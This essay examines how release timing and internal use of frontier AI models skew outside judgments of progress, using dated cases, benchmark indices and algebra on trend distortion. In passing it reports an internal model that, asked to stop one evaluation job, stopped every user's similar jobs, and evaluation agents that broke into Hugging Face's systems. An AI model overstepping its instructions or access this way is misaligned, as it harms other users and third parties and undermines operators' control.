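# How release timing and internal use of AI models distort outside judgments of progress

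## The path from a trained model to a public release

A company that builds large AI models usually has its own staff use a new model first, tests it, sometimes shares it with a few partners, and releases it to the public weeks or months after training ends. Some models are never released. Journalists, forecasters and legislators judge the pace of AI mostly from releases, but release dates depend on safety reviews and commercial decisions as well as on how good the models are.

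Outside commentators often conclude that AI progress has stalled or that everything is changing at once. Either judgment can be true of the models, but either can also result from release timing, since a company that holds back a strong model creates a quiet period followed by a jump.

### From pretraining to the first outside score

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, passed through nearly all the usual stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives dates for several of them. (A system card is the document in which a company reports tests of a model's abilities and risks.)

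The company starts with pretraining, in which it runs a huge amount of text through a neural network and adjusts the network until it predicts text well. Anthropic used text from the public internet, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant by rewarding the answers and conduct the company wants. During training, staff save and test "snapshots", which are copies of the model at successive points. Early snapshot tests of Mythos Preview suggested that it would be very strong. At this stage only the company knows this much, and it has no need to tell anyone. In a January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized companies for developing models in secret and announcing them only on release.

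Next comes internal deployment, when the company that built the model uses it for real work and not only for testing. Anthropic had previously let staff use a snapshot as soon as the tests during training looked good enough. For Mythos Preview it added a 24-hour hold, during which a small group ran about a dozen quick checks for dangerous behavior. It opened an early version to wide internal use on February 24. Wider use revealed problems that the checks had missed. Staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents, including one in which a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user. In the early weeks, employees also credited the model with several major research contributions of its own. On follow-up, each proved real but smaller than they had thought, or of a different kind. Insiders at this stage have evidence that nobody else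 has, though they may need weeks to interpret it correctly.

Before release, a company may also give outside testers access to the model. METR tested Mythos Preview at this stage, as did Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Anthropic also gave government bodies access to examine risks such as cyberattacks. One outside partner tested an early snapshot on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, rediscovered two. Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound because the testers didn't have time to let the model run all the experiments it needed.

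Evaluators can run out of hard tasks as well as time. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on a later model, Claude Mythos 5, and still could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

METR has also looked beyond single launches. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A few outsiders therefore knew a good deal about unreleased models weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

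A restricted release gives access to selected outside organizations or users. On April 7 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity work only. It said it restricted access mainly because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available. Anyone could read the company's test results, but only the selected organizations could check them by using the model.

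A model is in general release when anyone who signs up or pays can use it. Mythos Preview was not released this way that April. In June Anthropic (2026) described two configurations of a newer model: Claude Fable 5, which went into general release with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to trusted partners. The same underlying model can thus be in restricted and general release at once. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the signals that follow when outsiders can use a system: user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Purely internal use produces none of these, so outsiders learn what the company decides to tell them.

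The first independent benchmark score may come on release day or much later. METR's standard test alone takes one to two weeks or more. Its staff run a model six times on each task, roughly a thousand runs in all, restart runs that fail, and check for cheating. They publish once the model is public and they are confident in the estimate. METR's results came one day after release for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11 days after for Grok 4 and 45 days after for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, based on METR's log and the release dates in Epoch AI's data. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview on May 8, 31 days after the system card and 73 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model widely.

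### Three frontiers

Which AI model counts as the most capable depends on which models an observer knows about or can use. The internal frontier is the most capable model that exists anywhere at a given date. The documented frontier is the most capable model with published test results, whether or not the public can use it. The public frontier is the most capable model in general release.

An invented example illustrates how far apart a model's first internal deployment and its general release can be. Three companies each build one model, scored on a common scale of ability. The release delay is the time between those two events.

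| Model | Score | First internal deployment | Test results published | General release | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | January 5 | February 10 | February 10 | 36 days |
| B | 156 | March 1 | April 15 | July 20 | 141 days |
| C | 160 | May 20 | September 1 | September 1 | 104 days |

On June 1 the public frontier is model A, at 150. The documented frontier is model B, at 156, whose maker has published test results but only lets partners use it. The internal frontier is model C, at 160, and only its maker's staff know it exists. They cannot be sure it is the frontier, because they do not know what their rivals are running.

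Someone who follows only general releases sees no advance from February 10 to July 20, although the companies start using two stronger models internally during that time. On July 20 the public frontier rises six points with the release of a model that has already been in use for more than four months.

### Benchmarks, the ECI and the time horizon

Identifying the frontier requires ranking the models, usually by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems. Once models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can't show further gains. Epoch AI estimates that this tends to happen within one to three years. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 92 percent in March 2023 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a weaker model overall, scored 91 percent in September 2024. A benchmark that is too hard is no more useful. GPT-4 scored 1 percent on OTIS Mock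 AIME, a set of mock competition problems on which GPT-5 scored 91 percent in August 2025.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by merging many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's description, into one scale. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

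For an invented benchmark with D = 140 and α = 0.2, a model at 140 should score 50 percent, one at 150 about 88 percent, one at 160 about 98 percent, and one at 170 nearly 100 percent. The capability gain from 160 to 170 is as large as the gain from 140 to 150, but it adds less than two percentage points to the score. Measuring progress at that level requires harder benchmarks, which Epoch AI links to the older ones using models tested on both.

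Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. A high rank does not show that a model can do real work to an employer's standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models at the top of the index on actual tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the organization's standard for an employee.

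A shortage of hard tests also limits the index. Anthropic keeps its own version, built mostly on internal benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score had wide error bars. Anthropic warns that its figures are not comparable with the public ECI.

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task an AI model can manage, using the time the task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed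 every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone, and an AI agent typically finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

A doubling of the time horizon also represents different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

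METR's task set has come close to saturation too. In March, METR (2026) reported that its estimates were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20 percent. By May, its page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did badly on some of the work that calls for judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

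### What counts as internal deployment

Measuring a release delay requires knowing when internal deployment began, and researchers disagree about what the term covers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use almost the same words but add that the system must be operational, which separates internal deployment from development. On this definition, a model no longer counts as internally deployed once outsiders can use it.

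Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this definition is too narrow. They count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", whether or not customers have the same model. These tasks are work that shapes the developer's own AI research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. They argue that how freely a model acts inside a company, and who checks it, matter to the public as much after release as before. They propose calling models that only the developer can use "unreleased models", and grant that these pose a separate problem because outsiders can hardly assess them.

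The choice of definition changes the date from which a delay is measured. Suppose a company gives its staff a new model as a chat assistant on March 1, lets it write research code from April 1, and releases it on May 1. The delay is 61 days under the access definition and 30 under the privileged-task definition. For Mythos Preview, the two starting dates nearly coincide, because Anthropic opened its internal coding tools to the model as soon as the 24-hour check was over. The definitions differ on the end date, because exclusive access ended when Anthropic shared early versions with some external pilot users, while use for research could continue.

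A workable measure of delay starts with the first real use of any kind inside the company and ends at general release. Neither definition quite fits this measure. Exclusive access matters because it keeps outsiders from seeing the model, but it does not show that anyone has used the model for work. Privileged tasks do show that, but they leave out other real work, such as drafting documents or answering customers.

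It is also unclear what counts as the same model. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems can change continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, and Anthropic adjusted the training several times before producing the version its partners received. The 42 days between the staff's first use and the release to partners are therefore the age of a model still under development, and the finished version was younger.

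## How long companies use models before the public gets them

Anthropic published the date when its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview widely. For most other models, the earliest known date marks a different event, such as the end of pretraining or the first reports of a research project. The intervals in this table therefore measure different things, and a longer one does not always mean the public waited longer for a finished model.

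| Model | Starting point | General release | Time between | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | Good to within a month or so, but silent on internal use |
| o1 | Reports of the underlying research, by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months | The start belongs to a project, not to a finished model |
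| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, 9 to 12 months before January 2025 | June 2024, or October 2024 for the revised version | 2 to 9 months | One ambiguous remark |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use, February 24, 2026 | None; Claude Fable 5, of the same class, on June 9, 2026 | 105 days | Exact dates, but for two different models |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal testing under way by August 7, 2026 | Within days of September 3, 2026 | At least 27 days | Company dates that give only a minimum |
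| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Heavy internal use, disclosed August 14, 2026 | None planned at that time | Open-ended | Company statement, with no starting date |

GPT-4 is the usual example of a long wait. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished pretraining it about seven months before release, according to Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Consistent with this, OpenAI began looking for outside testers in August 2022, according to the GPT-4 system card, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) also cites OpenAI's statement that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision. Much of the wait therefore went into turning a raw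 text predictor into a product. None of these dates shows when employees began to rely on GPT-4 for real work.

OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before it answers. The research behind it was called Q* and existed by November 2023, so Buck counts o1 as a secret that OpenAI kept for ten months. At that point, however, Q* may have been little more than a promising method. OpenAI launched o1-preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. METR had received o1-mini on August 28 and o1-preview on September 3, so testable versions existed at least 15 and 9 days before launch, respectively. The release delay was therefore between about two weeks and ten months.

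The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a single remark in January 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the model's training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, the original about seven months before the remark and an improved version about three months before. The gap between training and release was therefore two to five months if Amodei meant the original, or six to nine months if he meant the improved version. "Training" could also mean pretraining alone or include post-training, and only in the second case would Anthropic have had a nearly finished product for that whole period.

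The Mythos dates are exact, but they refer to two different models. Anthropic found the model underlying Fable 5 only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on tests of autonomous work and cyberattack skills. The public therefore waited 105 days for roughly what Anthropic's staff had in February, though people could read the test results from April 7, for the last 63 of those days.

In some subjects, the public's wait continued past June. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, programs that screen requests. In Anthropic's own apps, requests about cybersecurity or biology that trigger them go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Access to both configurations was also suspended on June 12, after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, a third-party archive page, which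 says that Anthropic was working to restore access.

The public dates for GPT-6 Astra give a minimum for how long OpenAI ran the model before releasing it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, describes tests of Astra from the preceding few days, so the model was already running inside the company. OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not yet meet new security requirements. On September 3, it gave Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra models also went through a period of restricted internal deployment before more of the staff could use them as coding agents. The 27 days in the table may therefore include some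 time when OpenAI was testing Astra but few people were using it for work.

Companies use some models internally without planning to release them. In a risk report published on August 14, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The risk report covers the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so Model 2 probably existed by then. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes another internal model, Model 1, which was roughly level with Mythos Preview and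 Mythos 5. Anthropic did not expect to use Model 1 widely even among its own staff.

An average of these delays would mean little. It would be too low because it would leave out unreleased models, whose staff users have the longest head start. The well-known cases from before 2026 would push it too high, since the long waits for GPT-4 and o1 gave people a reason to look up the dates. The fall from seven months for GPT-4 to 105 days for Mythos also doesn't show that delays have halved, because the GPT-4 count starts at the end of pretraining. Anthropic finished pretraining Mythos Preview some time before February 24, so counting the same way would give a longer delay.

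### What a head start is worth

Buck used a thought experiment to express everything that insiders know early as a single number. Suppose a researcher outside the companies can choose between a crystal ball, which reveals everything the researcher would otherwise learn over the next n months, and a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with an employee's normal access to private information. In Buck's view, the two would be equally useful for helping AI go well if n were 2.5.

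Buck reached the number by judgment, after considering what employees learn about safety practice, model capabilities and technical methods. Safety practice counts most, because employees know far more than outsiders about how their company trains models to behave well, what problems come up, and how it prevents misuse. Model capabilities come next, with GPT-4 and o1 as the main examples. Secret algorithms and model designs count least, partly because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones, and outsiders can learn a lot from them about how training works. The employees Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but Buck did not run a proper survey and is "not very sure" of the result.

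The 2.5 months are therefore not an estimate of the release delay. Buck thinks employees now learn about capabilities only slightly sooner than outsiders, because companies release most models soon after training and testing them. Even for Mythos Preview, test results were public about six weeks after internal deployment. But Buck talks regularly to people at the companies and hears rumors that most people don't. A journalist or legislator without those contacts would probably gain more than 2.5 months from the same job.

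Employees see their own company's models before release but must wait, like everyone else, to learn about a rival's. Buck recalls that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people, including staff at American AI companies, had expected. The reaction to ChatGPT surprised even the people who built it.

METR had access to four companies' internal models in February and March 2026, which gave it a wider view than any single employee had. Its *Progress Report* says that agents at these companies could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. Examples include finding security flaws and rebuilding an existing program. The agents were significantly weaker at work that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. The *Progress Report* does not quantify how far the internal models were ahead of public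 ones.

Eight days into METR's study period, Anthropic's staff began using a model that the company later rated well above Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best. From that day, Anthropic's best internal model was clearly more capable than its best public one. Anthropic's dates don't show whether the other three companies had a similar gap.

### Why companies hurry or wait

A company that holds back a finished model risks losing customers to a rival. Buck thinks this pressure has shortened delays. OpenAI had a large lead after the success of ChatGPT, but the lead has shrunk, and holding back a leading model for seven months again would probably be too risky.

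The need for revenue also pushes companies to release models publicly. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors that revenue is growing. Participants cited financial pressure as a reason for public release in 10 of the 25 interviews. They also mentioned leaks and the companies' habit of boasting about new capabilities, both of which make a strong model hard to keep secret. In seven interviews, participants suggested that the government might stop companies from keeping research-capable AI to themselves.

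Safety work is the best-documented cause of delay. Some time before Astra's release, OpenAI agents running a cyberattack evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of it only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. OpenAI's tests then indicated that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the pause and the extra safety work had caused a delay of some weeks.

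Only part of that time adds to the release delay. A pause in training postpones a model for both staff and the public, while extra weeks spent on filters after staff have begun using the model delay only the public release.

Safeguards can also bring a release forward. To launch Fable 5 sooner, Anthropic made its classifiers broad and hard to evade, and put off making them more precise. As a result, some harmless requests go to a weaker model, but the public gets Fable 5 for everything else. Anthropic had no such arrangement for Mythos Preview, which it had judged too risky for general release. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, limiting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and releasing the rest to customers.

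Another reason to delay a release is that chips serving customers are not available for research. This trade-off came up in 10 of the interviews by Field and colleagues. One former researcher at a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do as much AI research as $1 million in salaries. If that is right, selling access to the model is a worse use of the chips than research unless customers pay a great deal for it.

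Companies also fear that rivals will copy their models. A developer can train a cheap model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and a rival can try this with any model it can query. One interviewee, a doctoral student, expected companies to keep their largest model private for this reason and sell smaller models distilled from it. Customers would then get new products regularly without ever using the best model. Anthropic has tried a less drastic defense with Fable 5, whose classifiers also react to distillation attempts and to work on building frontier models.

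These incentives grow stronger when a model can speed up AI research, because releasing it would also speed up competitors' research and reduce the company's advantage. Participants in 12 of the 25 interviews gave help to competitors as a reason for secrecy, more than gave any other reason.

In interviews in August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models able to contribute meaningfully to frontier AI development. Of the 20 researchers who answered clearly, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 gave mixed answers. Some of these 6 thought the outcome would vary by company, since Meta, for instance, had a more open culture than OpenAI. Of all 25 participants, 17 expected AI with advanced coding or research skills to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

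The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 agreed, and found many of them through their work on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. They used an AI model, Claude, to sort the transcripts into categories. The split is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. Still, the interviews show that more than a year before the events of late 2026, people close to the work had specific commercial reasons to expect more secrecy.

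### Evidence of a widening gap

The strongest claim of a widening gap comes from *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on November 24, 2026, and based on more than two dozen sources. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. According to the sources, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones.

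The report gives no benchmark scores or dates of first use for these models, so "far more powerful" could mean a few months of ordinary progress or something much larger. Some of the sources also want the companies to stop training new models, which gives them a motive to stress how powerful the existing ones are. But neither company denied the gap in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

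Mills points out that some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years. The proof was made with a research version of Claude that the company has not released. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. The companies clearly have powerful models that customers cannot use, but these results do not show how old the models are or how far ahead they are on other kinds of work.

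Anthropic's August report described a smaller gap. Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller step up from Mythos 5 than Mythos was from Opus 4.6, according to Axios. If Mills' sources are right about November, the gap grew considerably in three months. However, the two accounts are hard to compare because one is a company's formal assessment and the other comes from anonymous employees at two companies.

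On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). As long as the pause lasts, it will widen the gap between when the company starts using a model and when the public gets it. The same essay announced that Anthropic had postponed training of its next model by at least six weeks. The headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presented the news as a delayed release, though the article describes the postponed training.

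The two measures have different effects. The later training date holds back Anthropic's staff as well as the public, so it does not by itself lengthen the release delay. The release pause affects only outsiders, while staff can go on using any strong model that they already have. Since its end depends on progress with the filters, nobody can yet express it in days. (Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research, which slightly limits the advantage of having the model early.)

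Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and Nolan reported that its shares opened about 7 percent higher after it announced the slowdown. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investor pressure does not always shorten delays.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow even without safety pauses, because the same delay leaves the public further behind when models improve faster. If a measured ability doubles every six months, for example, a three-month delay leaves the public model at about 71 percent of the internal model's level. If it doubles every three months, the same delay leaves the public model at half.

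Patel also expects the delay to get longer, because a public release requires a lot of work that internal research does not, and this work distracts the company from the race to build the next model. The company has to build classifiers and user interfaces, secure the model on its cloud partners' systems, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for tasks that do nothing for AI research, such as making slides and animated videos.

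At the same time, Patel argues, companies will gain less from releasing their models. A company may expect to earn much more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models for a few more months. If each new release threatens more jobs, it could also provoke a backlash from the public or the government that quiet internal research would avoid. Patel therefore proposes requiring companies to release a model publicly before using it to build the next one.

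This forecast is based on incentives and depends on how competition develops. A company that needs sales to pay for its chips cannot ignore customers for long. Buck makes a similar forecast, but expects the leading company to hold models back if it is confident of being well ahead, for instance because its AI is speeding up its own research. Mills' report describes two companies with strong unreleased models, so each may have to release them to compete with the other. But if both hold back for safety reasons, neither loses customers to the other, and competition will do little to shorten the wait.

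### Ordinary updates still arrive within weeks

Most models do not raise the alarm that Mythos Preview and Astra did, and companies seem to release them much faster. A rough way to check this is to compare the date outside testers first got access with the launch date. Both dates are public for several models on miclchen's list. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it.

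| Model | First dated access for outside testers | Launch | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | May 13, 2024 | About 70 |
| o1-mini | August 28, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 22, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 12 |

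Each figure is the minimum time that some version of the model existed before launch. Staff may have used it for weeks before the testers saw it, and testers often received an early version that the company later changed. The table leaves out models whose makers never disclosed testing dates.

Other details suggest that the companies were in a hurry. Anthropic said that outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were done on "fairly short notice". Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. A company with months to spare could have given the testers more time in both cases. This fits Buck's impression that companies now release most models soon after they finish training and testing them.

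A company can update its public models often and still keep them well behind the one its staff use, as Anthropic's releases in the spring of 2026 show. After announcing Mythos Preview in April, the company released Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 before Fable 5 came out in June. Both Opus models were less capable than Mythos Preview, a fact Anthropic used in assessing their risks. Customers who switched to each new Opus model got two upgrades in about two months but were still using a weaker model than the one Anthropic's staff had used since February.

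## What a delay does to a measured trend

Simple algebra shows how release delays change a chart of AI progress. Let C be the capability of the best model that exists, measured on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line. The ECI can be used unchanged, but METR's time horizon must be converted to its logarithm, because the logarithm of a quantity that doubles at regular intervals rises at a steady rate.

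If capability grows at a constant rate g, the best model that a company first uses internally at date s has the capability

C(s) = C₀ + g × s,

where C₀ is the capability at date zero. The company releases that model to the public at date

t = s + L(s),

where L(s) is the release delay for a model first used at s. Someone inside the company could plot C against s. Outsiders mostly know only t, so they plot C against t. How far the two charts differ depends on whether L is constant, drifts in one direction or varies at random.

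### A constant delay

If L is the same for every model, then s = t − L, and outsiders plot

C₀ + g × (t − L) = C₀ + g × t − g × L.

The outsiders' line has the same slope as the insiders' line but lies g × L below it, so outsiders would measure the growth rate correctly but always underestimate the best existing model by that amount.

If a quantity doubles every D days and models are released L days late, the best internal model's value is 2^(L/D) times the best public model's. A delay of 2.5 months, or 76 days, is somewhat shorter than the public's 105-day wait for a model of Mythos Preview's class. With a 76-day delay, the best internal model's time horizon would be about 1.5 times the best public model's if time horizons double every 131 days, and about 1.8 times if they double every 90 days. If the best public model has GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the best internal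 model would have one of about 3 hours and 25 minutes at the slower pace and a little over 4 hours at the faster one.

Estimates of the doubling time differ a good deal. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, where they tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 and found a doubling about every seven months, possibly faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set, which cut the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, according to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* reported that the figure fell to 122.6 days after METR added new models in February. The newsletter's own estimate, based only on record-setting models since 2024, rose from 89 to 100 days with the same update.

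| Doubling time | Basis | Factor hidden by a 2.5-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, models since 2019 | 1.3 |
| 165 days | METR's original tasks, models since 2023 | 1.4 |
| 131 days | METR's enlarged task set, models since 2023 | 1.5 |
| 100 days | *AGI Progress Journal*, record-setting models since 2024 | 1.7 |
| 90 days | Round figure near the newsletter's earlier estimate | 1.8 |

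On the ECI, the same delay hides a fixed number of points. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 15.5 points a year in 2024 and 2025, so a 2.5-month delay hides about 3.2 points, almost exactly the difference between o3 (146.8) and GPT-5 (150).

A constant delay also shifts forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got dates between late 2028 and early 2031. Since their chart uses release dates, a company with a 2.5-month delay would have such a model 2.5 months before the forecast date. This shift is small compared with the forecast's range of more than two years. The choice of curve matters more. In the reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, steady exponential growth and several other curves fit the newer data about equally well. Steady growth reached one month in September 2028 on average,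 and a curve with accelerating growth did so in November 2027.

A hidden factor of 1.5 is not large next to the other uncertainties in the level either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures to allow for doubt about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's speed and another's would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. (ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, which is that METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks.)

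The level of METR's trend is already uncertain, and a constant delay makes it somewhat more so. The slope is much more reliable, so anything that changes it matters more.

### A delay that grows or shrinks

Take two models that a company first uses a short time ds apart. Capability rises by g × ds between them. If the delay changes by dL in the meantime, the release dates are ds + dL apart, so the measured growth rate is

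g × ds / (ds + dL) = g / (1 + L′),

where L′ = dL/ds is the number of months by which the delay changes for each month of development.

Suppose the delay rises from 2 to 5 months over 12 months of development. A company first uses one model in January 2025 and releases it that March. It first uses the next in January 2026 and releases it that June. Outsiders see 12 months of progress spread over 15 months. L′ is 3/12, or 0.25, and the measured rate is g/1.25, so growth looks 20 percent slower than it is. A true doubling time of 131 days would appear to be 164 days.

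If the delay falls from 7 to 2 months over 24 months of development, L′ is −5/24 and 24 months of progress is released over 19 months. Growth then looks about 26 percent faster than it is, so a doubling time of 131 days would appear to be 104 days.

These errors are noticeable, but METR's change of task set had an effect of the same size. It shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days, making growth look 26 percent faster even though release dates did not change. The statistical uncertainty is also similar, since the range around the 122.6-day estimate in *AGI Progress Journal* is 99.6 to 149.1 days, or roughly 20 percent either way. A drift in delays of this size could therefore go undetected in METR's data. A steadily shortening delay could also look like a slight upward bend in the curve, and it is unclear from the data whether there is such a bend.

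Shortening delays can speed up a measured trend only temporarily. A delay can't fall below zero, so cutting it from seven months to zero adds seven months' worth of progress to the measured trend, however quickly the cut happens. Once the delay stops falling, the measured slope returns to g.

A lengthening delay has no such limit. When a company stops releasing models, its newest public model gets a month older every month, and outsiders measure no progress from that company, no matter what models its staff are using. Anthropic's pause on general releases has this effect on its part of the chart while the pause lasts. At the other extreme, a company may release two models on the same day even though it built them months apart. L′ is then −1, and the chart shows a vertical jump.

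### Irregular delays and the wait between releases

Delays also vary from model to model without any trend. On average, this flattens a line fitted to release dates, because release dates then spread out more widely than development dates while the range of capabilities stays the same. If V(s) is the variance of the development dates and V(L) the variance of the delays, and the two are unrelated, the fitted slope is on average about

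g × V(s) / (V(s) + V(L)).

Suppose that delays typically differ from their average by 2 months, so that V(L) is 4, and that companies develop models at an even pace. Over 12 months of development, V(s) is 12 and the measured slope is 25 percent too low. Over 24 months, V(s) is 48 and the error is 8 percent. Over six years, the error is about 1 percent.

In a short series, a delay can distort the trend in either direction. A late release near the start of the period makes growth look faster because it gives a weak model a later date, while a late release near the end makes growth look slower. Charts that show only record-setting models avoid some of this error. If a company holds a model back until a rival has released a better one, that model never sets a record and is left out of the fit.

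The public frontier also ages between releases. Suppose a company releases its best model every T months, each after a delay of L. On release day, the newest public model is L months old, counting from its first internal use. Just before the next release it is L + T months old. Averaged over time, its age is

L + T/2.

With a delay of 2.5 months and a release every 3 months, the best public model is 4 months old on average. At a 131-day doubling time, someone who looks at that model on a typical day underestimates current capability by a factor of about 1.9. The factor is 1.5 on release day and 2.4 on the day before the next release.

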